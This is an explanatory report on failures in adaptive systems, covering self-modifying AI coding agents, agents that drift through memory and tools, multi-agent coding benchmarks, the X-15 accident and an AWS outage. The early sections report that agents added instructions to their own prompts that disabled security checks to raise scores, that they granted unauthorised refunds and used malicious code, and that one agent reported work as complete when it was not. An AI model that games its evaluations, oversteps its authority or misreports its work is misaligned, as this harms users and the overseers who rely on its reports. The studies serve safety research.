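| tasks that penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

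Training on the clean benchmark removed almost none of the unsafe code, because unsafe code passed it as easily as safe code. Only tasks written with knowledge of the flaw helped, and even then the altered DGM kept its old unsafe tool alongside a new safe one. Rolling back to a version from before the tainted benchmark would be simpler, if someone had saved one and knew when the problem began.

SICA's reviewers did not stop the flaw either. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed the change as a way to raise the score. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent that proposes edits flagged the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested softening it, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed in. The researchers then added a fourth reviewer to look for security problems. It approved the first unsafe proposal, and half the held-out solutions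 were unsafe after that decision. It rejected the next unsafe proposal, and none of the held-out solutions were unsafe afterward.

### Drift through memory, tools and instructions

Agents can also learn bad behavior from their own experience, without anyone tampering with a benchmark. Shao and colleagues described this drift in 2025 and called it "misevolution". Liu, Yu and colleagues used the term in the February 2026 update of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and tested 11 open and closed models.

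The memory test had 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. Another language model judged the answers. In customer service, ten of the 11 models went from unsafe answers in at most 10% of cases to at least 90%. Unsafe answers included offering refunds that nobody had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field. The researchers had designed the records, so the test measures how a misleading memory affects an agent, not how often agents build up such a memory by themselves.

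Strictly speaking, making a tool is self-modification but adding to memory is not, because memory is data. In 25 cases, an agent wrote a tool for one task and then received a similar but more sensitive task. It reused the tool with an unsafe result in 24% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. When agents looked for outside code and found repositories with malicious additions, they went ahead in 82% to 95% of 371 cases. Liu and colleagues compare these rates with a rate of zero before the agents began to evolve, but that comparison means little for tool reuse, because an agent without a stored tool has nothing to reuse.

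A written reminder to treat such code as unsafe cut the rate for malicious repositories from 86% to 3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88% to 83% with ByteDance's Doubao model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of unsafe reuse of its own tools stayed at 40%. A general warning seems to make some agents more cautious with outside code than with their own.

The remaining experiment found no harm. Agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then tried 30 attacks that hid commands in web pages. With the rewritten file, successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest of four models, from 11 to 10 and from 7 to 4 for the middle two, and from 1 to 0 for the strongest.

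This result is much narrower than the memory and tool findings, because it comes from four open models that all used the same rewritten file, which came from a single agent. Over a third of the forum's most popular posts discussed safety or attacks, so the agents had been reading a good deal of security advice. The two sets of results are compatible because the agents that became less safe had learned from rewarded shortcuts, while the one that became slightly more careful had read warnings.

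### Tracing a bad behaviour to the edit that caused it

The engineer in the billing example had lost both the code that ran at two in the morning and the measurements that had prompted it. The DGM and Hyperagents keep both, along with the score of each version. An engineer can therefore read the code that ran, which is the first assumption of ordinary debugging.

Roesner and Kohno's study is the best evidence that unsafe behavior can be traced to an agent's edits to itself. The unsafe instruction appeared by the first and second generations in two runs of SICA, and by the third and second in two runs of Hyperagents. The researchers could quote the words that each agent had added to its own instructions. The agents produced no unsafe solutions before evolving or after evolving on clean tasks, and the unsafe solutions stopped when a later generation of Hyperagents deleted the instruction. The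 agents made other edits in the same generations, so this evidence is slightly weaker than undoing one change and repeating the test, but there is little doubt that the instruction was the cause.

However, the researchers knew which flaw to look for, and someone reading the edits without that knowledge might have missed it. Under SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a reasonable-sounding instruction that allowed the check to be switched off "when needed", then switched it off in all 30 solutions. In the altered DGM, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that was unsafe by default but never used it, so the fault had no visible effect. It might have one if someone put a different model into the same harness. When the affected DGM agent evolved further on tainted tasks, 23 of its 29 unsafe solutions came from its unsafe tool. The other six did not, so removing the tool might not have prevented them.

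Small regressions are harder to trace than flaws that appear every time. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so the debugging assumption that the same inputs reproduce a failure holds only on average. If a version solves two fewer of 60 tasks than its parent, its score falls by more than three percentage points, but the drop may be due to chance.

Some hyperagents began recording such losses themselves. One noted that its accuracy in judging papers had fallen from 61% to 52%, while the share of papers it accepted had risen from 53% to 94%. It attributed this to version 65 overcorrecting an earlier bias. The diagnosis is plausible, since chance could explain some of the lost accuracy but is unlikely to explain a 41-point rise in acceptances. However, the next entry records a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection, but no test that reversed only the suspected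 change. Engineers can use an agent's explanation of its own regression as a lead, but they should consider that the same program made the suspect edits.

Comparing several runs can narrow down the cause of a failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases each edit on two failures of the same version, or on two versions that attempted the same task, when the archive allows it. In the paper's simplified model, a single failure could come from any part of the harness that the task requires, while two failures with a shared cause must come from a part that both tasks require. With a fixed Qwen model, the system raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. An engineer could use the same comparisons if the two failures share a cause.

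All of this depends on having one complete history. The OpenClaw agents kept what they learned in six kinds of places, including logs, program code, skill files and the file of core instructions. An engineer who restored only the core instructions would leave the changes in the other places intact.

With a complete archive, an engineer could find the first bad version in a line of 64 by testing about six of them, because each test halves the range. This requires a reliable test for the bad behaviour, enough repetitions to rule out chance, and a fault that persists in every version after it first appears. None of these studies tried this method on an unexpected fault deep in a long line of edits, where later changes may depend on the one that needs to be removed.

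## Experiments with agents that must coordinate

The agents in the self-editing experiments worked alone, so no partner depended on their plans. The early experiments on commitment also used a single agent, and measured how firmly it should hold to a plan while its surroundings change.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette described Tileworld, a simulated grid with a robot in it, in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). The robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes while the grid changes unpredictably. Researchers can adjust both the robot and the grid, so they can vary one feature and hold the rest constant.

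Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it closes. They varied how fast the holes appeared and disappeared, how long the agent took to plan a route, and how much of a plan it carried out before reconsidering. A "bold" agent finishes its plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

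Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and planning takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 30. If the hole closes after 20 units, only the bold agent scores. Now suppose planning takes a tenth of a unit and the hole closes after five units. The bold agent keeps walking towards the closed hole, while the cautious agent turns away at its next step, having spent very little time planning.

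The best degree of commitment therefore depends on how fast the world changes and how long replanning takes, as Kinny and Georgeff found. Bold agents do better when planning is slow, whereas cautious agents do better when planning is quick and the world changes fast. This qualifies Jennings's summary, in which bold agents did better at every rate of change. The more sophisticated convention he mentions avoids much of the trade-off, because the agent keeps its plan until something relevant happens, such as its target disappearing. This is close to Cohen and Levesque's rule that an agent may drop a goal it believes impossible.

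In later experiments with a fuller version of Tileworld, agents again did better when they ignored most new options while carrying out a plan, but how much better varied considerably with the environment. So there is probably no single right setting to copy into a web service.

A bold agent is easier for others to plan around, which is the main reason for making commitments to them. Tileworld has only one agent, so no other agent can benefit. The experiments can measure how much an agent loses by keeping a plan too long, but not how much a partner loses when the agent abandons its plan.

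### Two coding agents and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of language-model agents a job in which each had to rely on the other. Both agents start from the same version of a real open-source program. Each receives a description of one new feature and cannot see its partner's description. They work in separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time, but cannot see each other's code. Each may take up to 100 actions.

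At the end, the benchmark merges the two sets of changes, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts such as different indentation styles. It then runs the tests for both features. The pair fails if the changes still cannot be merged or if either feature fails its tests.

The 652 tasks come from 12 software libraries in four programming languages. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines in one or two files. In 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when simply merged. But the researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features and checked that it passed all the tests, so every pair of agents had a way to succeed.

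For comparison, a single agent built both features. In pairs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as when one agent did all the work. Across all five models, the average loss was about 30%. The two Qwen models lost less, but they solved far fewer tasks alone, so their success rates had less room to fall. The loss was greatest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination only when the coding is easy.

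In the revised version of the paper, for a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. So splitting the work, which requires explanations that an agent working alone doesn't need to give, does not by itself explain the loss. Weak coding doesn't explain it either, because pairs of the best models still failed about half the time when each agent could build its own feature alone.

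In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If two agents are equally likely to do their parts and work independently, a 68.6% success rate means each does its part about 83% of the time. At that rate, three agents would all succeed 57% of the time and four would all succeed 47% of the time. The measured results are well below this, which suggests that each additional agent also makes the others' work harder. But the tasks came from only three groups of features, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other programs.

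### What the messages achieved

The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to send messages. Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs with messaging switched off and found no statistically significant difference in success.

The messages did, however, significantly reduce the number of conflicts between the two sets of changes for four of the five models. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Runs without conflicts also contained more references to specific line numbers, averaging 32.6 compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts.

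Agents that agree on who will edit which lines avoid overwriting each other, but their code can still be incompatible. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values to use. Their changes merged without a conflict, but the task failed.

Ordering every agent to send a plan first might not halve the conflicts, because the agents chose when to plan, and those that planned early may have been on tasks that were easier to divide. The pattern held in seven of eight bands of difficulty, which makes that explanation less likely, but only an experiment that assigned early planning at random would rule it out. Khatua and colleagues tried improving the agents' prompts, with marginal gains.

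### Why the pairs failed

To find the underlying causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each to one of three groups.

- **Expectation, 42%.** One agent clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment, 32%.** An agent did not do what it had promised, or the agents never established a promise that the partner could check.
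- **Communication, 26%.** The agents failed to exchange information or decisions. In one run, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

These shares are rough because they come from only 50 runs. The 95% range for commitment failures is about 21% to 46%, and the range for expectation failures overlaps most of it. The order of the causes could easily change in a larger sample.

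In the paper's example of a commitment failure, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 that would run before anything else in a function. It later reported the work complete, with a tick mark, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the report because it could not see the other copy of the program.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with users who may be trying to mislead them, but an agent working in a separate copy of a program has to trust its partner's account. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis. It fits the large share of expectation failures better than it fits the missing check, where the partner trusted a report it should have doubted.

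The successful pairs suggest a more practical remedy. They made promises specific enough to leave little room for interpretation, such as dividing a file at a particular line. Some agents offered their partner a choice between complete plans that specified what both would do. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents also paste the exact form of a new function into their messages and test the combined code before they declare it safe. In Singh's terms, these practices turn a vague promise into a commitment whose result the creditor can check.

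### Failures in 1,642 recorded runs

CooperBench covers one kind of work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for common failures across seven open-source systems in which several language-model agents work together. Some imitate a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer and tester. In others, one agent directs several specialists. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks, depending on the system and its benchmark.

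Six experts began with about 150 traces, the complete records of what the agents wrote and did. Each trace averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without a fixed list of failures and kept reading traces until they stopped finding new kinds of failure, by which point they had identified 14.

Three people then labelled the same traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each of three rounds. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They reached this high figure after spending about ten hours settling their disagreements. A further round was a better test of the definitions because it used two systems and two benchmarks that had not been used to develop them. Agreement in that round was 0.79.

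OpenAI's o1 model labelled all 1,642 traces. Its labels agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.77. It missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported did not match their labels.

Adding up the individual failures gives these shares for the paper's three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Most common failure in it |
|---|---|---|
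| System design | 44% | repeating steps already completed (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | acting differently from one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | checking incorrectly (9.1%) |

The percentages are shares of labelled failures, and one run can contain several, so the table does not mean that 44% of runs failed because of bad design. An earlier version of the study reported 42%, 37% and 21%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures.

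The category names also imply causes. An agent that ignores its instructions counts as a system design failure, although a weak model could do the same in a well-designed system. Cemri and colleagues defend this choice with experiments that changed the design but kept the same model. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, a subordinate agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4%. Adding a check of the program against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. These gains support the view that design matters, but many tasks still failed, and the programming benchmark had only 30 problems.

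Labels for specific causes need more caution than labels for broad categories. Cemri and colleagues found that some failures with similar symptoms tend to occur together, and warn that an automated labeller may confuse them. *MAESTRO* (2026) compared several language models as judges of failed runs and found that they could assign different causes even when given the same evidence and definitions. Some failures also fit no single label, such as one described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which agents settled on a midpoint estimate because they were trying to reach a consensus.

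### Whether newer models coordinate better

The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Most of the traces from Cemri and colleagues come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the first version of CooperBench used models from 2025. Other work from 2026 reports similar results. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) studied agents that cooperate without a fixed communication protocol. According to Khatua and colleagues, they found that models that could solve a task alone did worse when they had to collaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (June 2026) still reported that two models together perform worse than one.

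These results do not show whether the gap has narrowed. The rise from 25% in the first version of CooperBench to three out of ten in the revised one is weak evidence of progress, because the first figure is for two leading models and the second may cover different models or tasks. To measure a trend, researchers would need to run successive models on the same tasks, both alone and in pairs.

A higher score for pairs would not be enough to show that agents coordinate better. Suppose a new model raises the success rate for pairs from 25% to 40%, and for single agents from 50% to 80%. Pairs would do much better than before, but they would still succeed only half as often as one agent working alone. A smaller gap could also be misleading, because pairs lose less on easy tasks. As models get better at coding, the benchmark becomes easier for them, so the gap may shrink even if agents are no better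 at handling difficult joint projects.

### Telling broken promises from conflicting ones

These failures need different repairs. If an agent breaks its promises, somebody has to check its work. If it never states its plans, requiring it to announce them may help. If two agents both keep their promises and the result is still bad, one of the promises has to change, because closer checking will only confirm that each agent did what it said.

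The two studies of language-model agents can separate some of these cases:

| What went wrong | Khatua and colleagues | Cemri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An agent did not state its plan | visible in the messages; part of "communication" (26%) | closest label is withholding information (0.85%) |
| An agent stated a plan and broke it | part of "commitment" (32%) | only indirectly, under acting differently from one's reasoning (13.2%) |
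| A partner disregarded a stated plan | "expectation" (42%) | closest label is ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) |
| Both kept their promises, and the promises conflicted | no separate category | no separate category |

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable because one column covers the main causes of 50 failed runs and the other covers all labelled failures in a much larger collection.

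CooperBench comes closest to identifying a broken promise. Its "commitment" group can't be used to count them, because it also includes promises too vague to verify. But the benchmark keeps the messages and each agent's changes from before the merge, so an investigator could look for the missing check in the agent's own changes. The agent broke its promise if the check isn't there, but if it is, the agent's report was true and the merge lost the check.

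The traces that Cemri and colleagues collected are harder to use in this way. An agent that reasons its way to one action and takes another is inconsistent, but it has broken a commitment only if it promised the first action to a partner, and it may never have told anyone about that action.

Neither study was designed to find conflicts between kept commitments. In CooperBench, the joint solutions guarantee that the two features are compatible, so the agents' goals never exclude each other as those of the speed and budget agents do. Their more detailed promises can still conflict, for example if one agent promises to leave a function's inputs unchanged and the other promises to add one. CooperBench would probably label this as incompatible design decisions, whether or not the agents had announced those decisions or kept to them.

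The systems that Cemri and colleagues studied usually give all the agents one shared task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of failures for agents that work for different people and keep some information private. It allows for an action that faithfully serves one agent's owner but is a failure for another agent's owner. The budget agent's removal of ten servers would be an example, as would many of the price changes that competing pricing programs make in real markets.

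An experiment could isolate these conflicts by extending the CooperBench design. Half of the agent pairs would get goals with a known joint solution, and the rest would get goals that cannot both be met. Before starting work, each agent would register its promises and a test for each one. The researchers would run those tests on the agent's own changes and then on the merged program. A promise is broken if its test fails on the agent's own changes. If every test passes on the separate changes but the merged program fails, the promises either conflict or leave out something both agents needed. The known joint solutions would help to distinguish conflicts from omissions.

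## Adaptive flight control in an accident and in flight tests

On 15 November 1967, an adaptive controller contributed to the loss of the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, and the death of its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only accident to have killed crew aboard an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

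### How the MH-96 set its own gain

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The X-15 climbed under rocket power, sometimes above nearly all the atmosphere, and glided back to land about 12 minutes after release. At the top of a high flight, its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. Lower down, the pressure of the oncoming air reached 1,889 pounds per square foot, and the same tail movement turned the aircraft far more sharply, so no single control gain suited both conditions.

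Designers can handle this with a table of gains for different speeds and heights, but they need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately beforehand. The third X-15 had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, which looked for the right gain in flight. *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), a report by NASA, the US space agency, explains the method. For pitch, the movement of the nose up or down, it worked like this:

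1. A simple model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. After a sudden stick movement, the desired rate covered about 63% of the change in half a second.
2. The controller subtracted the measured rate from the desired one, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.
3. A filter picked out any oscillation near the frequency at which the loop would start to become unstable.
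4. If the oscillation was stronger than a set level, the controller lowered the gain. If it was weaker, the controller raised it.

A server-scaling loop could do the same by raising its gain until the number of servers began to swing slightly, then reducing the gain. On the X-15, this method let the gain rise as the air thinned and fall as it thickened, so the aircraft would respond to the stick in much the same way throughout the flight.

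However, the oscillation was only an indirect measure of whether the controller's gain was right. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements could contain the frequency that the filter was set to detect, and the controller would then lower a gain that was not too high. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* also describes the opposite error. A large, slow signal could drive the electronics to their limit and hide the oscillation, so the controller would keep raising a gain that was already too high.

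Slack in the mechanical controls caused a similar problem. It absorbed small movements, so the loop did not oscillate until something disturbed the aircraft, and the gain could stay at its maximum during re-entry even as the air grew denser. All of these errors can occur without the slow gain drift of the Rohrs counterexample.

### The record before the accident

The MH-96 flew 65 times between December 1961 and the accident. On its first flight, the yaw channel, which controlled the nose's left and right movement, began to oscillate, and the pilot switched it off before landing. Later flights took the aircraft as high as 354,200 feet. In those 65 flights, NASA counted only two persistent failures that affected the controller's performance, and the pilot noticed just one of them.

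Pilots rated the adaptive aircraft about as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains, and higher in thin air. During re-entry, the MH-96's high gain damped most of the swings before the air pressure rose quickly. The fixed-gain aircraft were often still swinging at that point, when a badly timed correction by the pilot could easily make the swings worse. In the same report, a pilot calls the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" in re-entry and in flight above the atmosphere.

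Thompson and Welsh found that the gain was rarely at its ideal value, although only extreme errors mattered. On two flights before the accident, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. One incident began when the pilot commanded modest pitch and some roll at the same time. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far too high for the conditions, and the tail surfaces were soon moving as fast as they could. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so the pitch movements left no capacity for controlling roll.

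### The last flight

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a sequence of events with clock times to the second. The table converts these to minutes and seconds after release.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Sparking in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
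| 1:27 | He switches his main attitude display to a precision mode |
| 1:33–1:53 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, further than planned, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:21 | He reports losing automatic damping in pitch and roll |
| 2:58 | He starts operating the control rockets directly with the left-hand stick |
| 3:32 | He says the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
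| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin, upside down in a steep dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 drives the tail surfaces into a sustained oscillation |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The gain was too high at some points in this flight and too low at others. Flight data published by Thompson and Welsh show that the electrical noise repeatedly pushed the gain below its proper level and slowed its recovery. The low gain weakened damping and also affected the small rockets that steered the X-15 in thin air, because the MH-96 used its gain to determine when to engage them. Barshi and colleagues describe the rockets as working only intermittently, which would have made the heading harder to hold.

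When the fatal oscillation began, the gain was too high, although the noise had ended 44 seconds earlier. NASA attributes the oscillation to the same kind of saturation as in the two earlier incidents. The tail surfaces moved at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second and could not keep up with the commands. This lag added delay to a loop that already had too much gain. Adams also needed to roll the aircraft upright, but the pitch oscillation was using the surfaces that controlled roll.

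The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways. The analyses differ slightly on what caused these loads. According to NASA's 1971 report, the loss of control allowed the violent motions left over from the spin to continue until they exceeded the aircraft's structural limits. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillating control surfaces produced the destructive loads.

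### Displays, workload and ground control

The oscillation began after the aircraft entered the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) argue in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that failures of the electrical, control and instrument systems also influenced the pilot's decisions.

Adams's main attitude display had two modes, and pilots used the precision mode only occasionally. Barshi and colleagues found that when he took control of the rockets, his movements fitted the normal mode, although the display was still in the precision mode. He may therefore have been correcting an error the display was not showing, while the heading error grew. He also had an extremely heavy workload, with several malfunctions to manage and experiments to carry out.

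The controllers on the ground didn't alert Adams, and told him that he was on track and looking good. Above most of the atmosphere, an aircraft can keep to its planned path with its nose pointing elsewhere. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended a heading display for the control room. But the controllers had other signs of trouble, including erratic data from the aircraft and the pilot's own reports. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when these signs were clear. They also blame management for not requiring environmental tests before the experimental equipment flew.

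Sources disagree about whether vertigo contributed to the accident. Popular Science reports that the investigation considered it a contributing factor and the only explanation for Adams not noticing the drift. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation and found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. The misread display and the workload could also explain why he didn't notice the drift.

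Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to the left-hand stick, but the evidence suggests that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues believe that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. The safe fallback depended on an overloaded pilot remembering to select it.

### What the simulation adds to the record

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) examines how the controller and the aircraft might have interacted to cause the crash. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, described an earlier version of the work, which combined a simulation of the aircraft's motion in all directions with a reconstruction of the MH-96 controller.

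The simulation modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spinning dive. The adaptive gain began to oscillate, and the controller could not bring the nose back under control. The real flight had a similar drift, spin and oscillation.

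The resemblance shows that such a loss of effectiveness could be enough to cause much of the sequence, but not that the loss occurred. Dydek and colleagues assumed the 80% figure, and they worked out the order of events from radio transcripts because they believed recorded data from the flight were unavailable. The data published by Thompson and Welsh point to a different effect, in which noise disturbed the gain. The simulation also didn't reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. Since the real oscillation began after that recovery, the simulation explains the last half-minute least well.

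Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. Under the same simulated failure, the aircraft recovered and completed its flight. In the conference paper, they also claim that all roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

That claim is much too strong. The new controller was designed to handle a loss of control effectiveness, the same failure that the simulation assumed. It accounts for limits on how far the surfaces can move, but the recorded oscillation ran into the limit on how fast they can move. It also uses measurements of the angles at which the air meets the aircraft, which the X-15's instruments did not show reliably at high altitude. The result still shows that later theory can handle a sudden failure that a reconstruction of the MH-96 could not. The 2010 design also adjusts its gains according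 to flight conditions, so it uses some of the advance knowledge that the MH-96 was meant to do without.

### Simple adaptive controllers on an F/A-18

NASA returned to adaptive flight control with a project on keeping damaged aircraft controllable. In 2009, it consulted researchers, companies and other government agencies about a new flight experiment. They decided that the experiment should demonstrate a simple but effective adaptive controller and study how pilots interact with one.

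In 2011, NASA completed ten research flights with a heavily modified F/A-18 fighter that had a separate research control system. Two pilots compared three adaptive controllers of increasing complexity with a non-adaptive one, using dynamic manoeuvres and precision flying tasks chosen to expose problems. All three adaptive controllers compared the aircraft's response with that of a reference model. The most complex added one more adjustable parameter for each axis.

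The control system simulated several kinds of failure and damage. Some made the aircraft less stable in pitch and roll, and others linked the axes, so that a command in one also caused motion in another. The pilots rated each combination on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for an uncontrollable aircraft. The scale accounts for how hard the pilot has to work, so two controllers that follow a path equally well can get different ratings.

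The adaptive controllers coped with simulated failures and damage. They improved performance and handling about as much as a considerably more complex neural-network controller from an earlier NASA project. In flights with that earlier controller, engineers had simulated a failure of a tail surface. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but it also produced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft rocking from side to side.

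The F/A-18 flights also revealed several ways in which the pilot and the adaptive controller could interfere with each other. The pilot acts as a second feedback loop. Suppose damage halves the aircraft's response to the stick. If the pilot moves the stick twice as far and the controller also doubles its gain, the aircraft turns twice as sharply as the pilot intended. If the pilot then reverses the stick while the controller is still adjusting, the next correction may be wrong too. The two scaling loops in the web service failed in much the same way, but a pilot, unlike those loops, can notice the problem and change strategy.

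NASA's engineers identified design changes to address these interactions. Simulations without a pilot could have failed to reveal the interactions, because a pilot also adapts, and does so differently from flight to flight.

Another series of eight flights compared nine control designs, three of them adaptive. One pilot repeated the same task with each design under two simulated failures that degraded stability and control. Judging by the pilot's ratings, the adaptive designs gave the greatest overall benefit. This is a fairer comparison than testing adaptation only against an unmodified controller, because some of the other designs were intended to tolerate uncertainty without adapting. But a different pilot or task might have changed the ranking.

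NASA later used an F/A-18 to test an adaptive controller for rockets, as VanZwieten, Orr and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*. The controller was already part of the standard autopilot design for the Space Launch System, NASA's heavy rocket. The tests gave engineers flight experience with it before it had to steer a rocket.

### How much weight the flights can bear

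One loss in 65 flights gives only a very rough estimate of the MH-96's accident rate. If every flight carried the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one loss in 2,600 flights to one in 12. A comparison with the other X-15s is also inconclusive. The three aircraft made 199 flights in all, so even if the controller made no difference, a single fatal accident would have happened to the adaptive aircraft about one time in three. That aircraft also had different displays, which makes it harder to attribute the difference in accidents to its controller.

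The evidence for the mechanism is stronger. The earlier losses of roll control show that saturation could raise the gain too far and leave the pilot without roll control even when the aircraft was not recovering from a spin. A controller that raises its gain whenever it detects no oscillation therefore needs a way to recognise when saturation has hidden an oscillation. Engineers can draw this lesson from the accident without knowing the accident rate.

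The F/A-18 flights also support the specific conclusion that simple adaptive controllers can improve a real aircraft's handling under the failures NASA chose to simulate. They can't establish that such controllers are safe in routine service. Even if one flight in ten ended in a loss of control, about a third of ten-flight series would have no such loss.

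## Cloud outages caused by automation

Unlike the X-15, which had a single adaptive controller that its pilot could have switched off, a cloud service depends on many automatic systems that update addresses, assign servers and redirect traffic. A change by one of them can set off several others. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing capacity, had an outage of more than 14 hours in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a fault in one of these automatic systems, which left a database called DynamoDB without any network addresses. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the fault had already set off further failures that lasted until the afternoon of 20 October.

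| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's main address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the address records as the source of the outage |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the records, but new virtual machines still cannot start |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the server managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual machines begin to start again, many without a working network connection |
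| 5:30 a.m. | Some load balancers begin to produce connection errors |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover, which ends those errors |
| 1:50 p.m. | Virtual machines start normally again |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last affected container services recover, and AWS dates the end of the event to this time |

### How a clean-up deleted the plan in use

To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS) and gets the numerical address of a load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region and their capacity keeps changing, so AWS uses software to update the DNS records.

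One component, the planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly issues a plan that lists them and the share of traffic each should receive. Three other components, called enactors, apply the plans. They work independently at separate sites so that a failure at one site cannot stop the updates.

Before an enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to each of DynamoDB's endpoints, the names customers use to reach the service, retrying each one until it succeeds. Finally, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it just applied.

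Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later described the sequence in a conference talk. Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Howard made up the plan numbers below for illustration.

| Step | What happened | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A finds that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use | Check a plan's age before starting |
| 2 | A repeatedly fails to get its turn at some endpoints | Wait and retry until the plan is in place everywhere |
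| 3 | The planner issues many newer plans | Respond to changes in health and capacity |
| 4 | Enactor B installs plan 145 everywhere and starts its clean-up | Apply the latest plan, then delete very old ones |
| 5 | A gets its turn and replaces plan 145 with plan 110 | Finish the plan |
| 6 | B deletes plan 110, and the main endpoint loses all its addresses | Delete very old plans |

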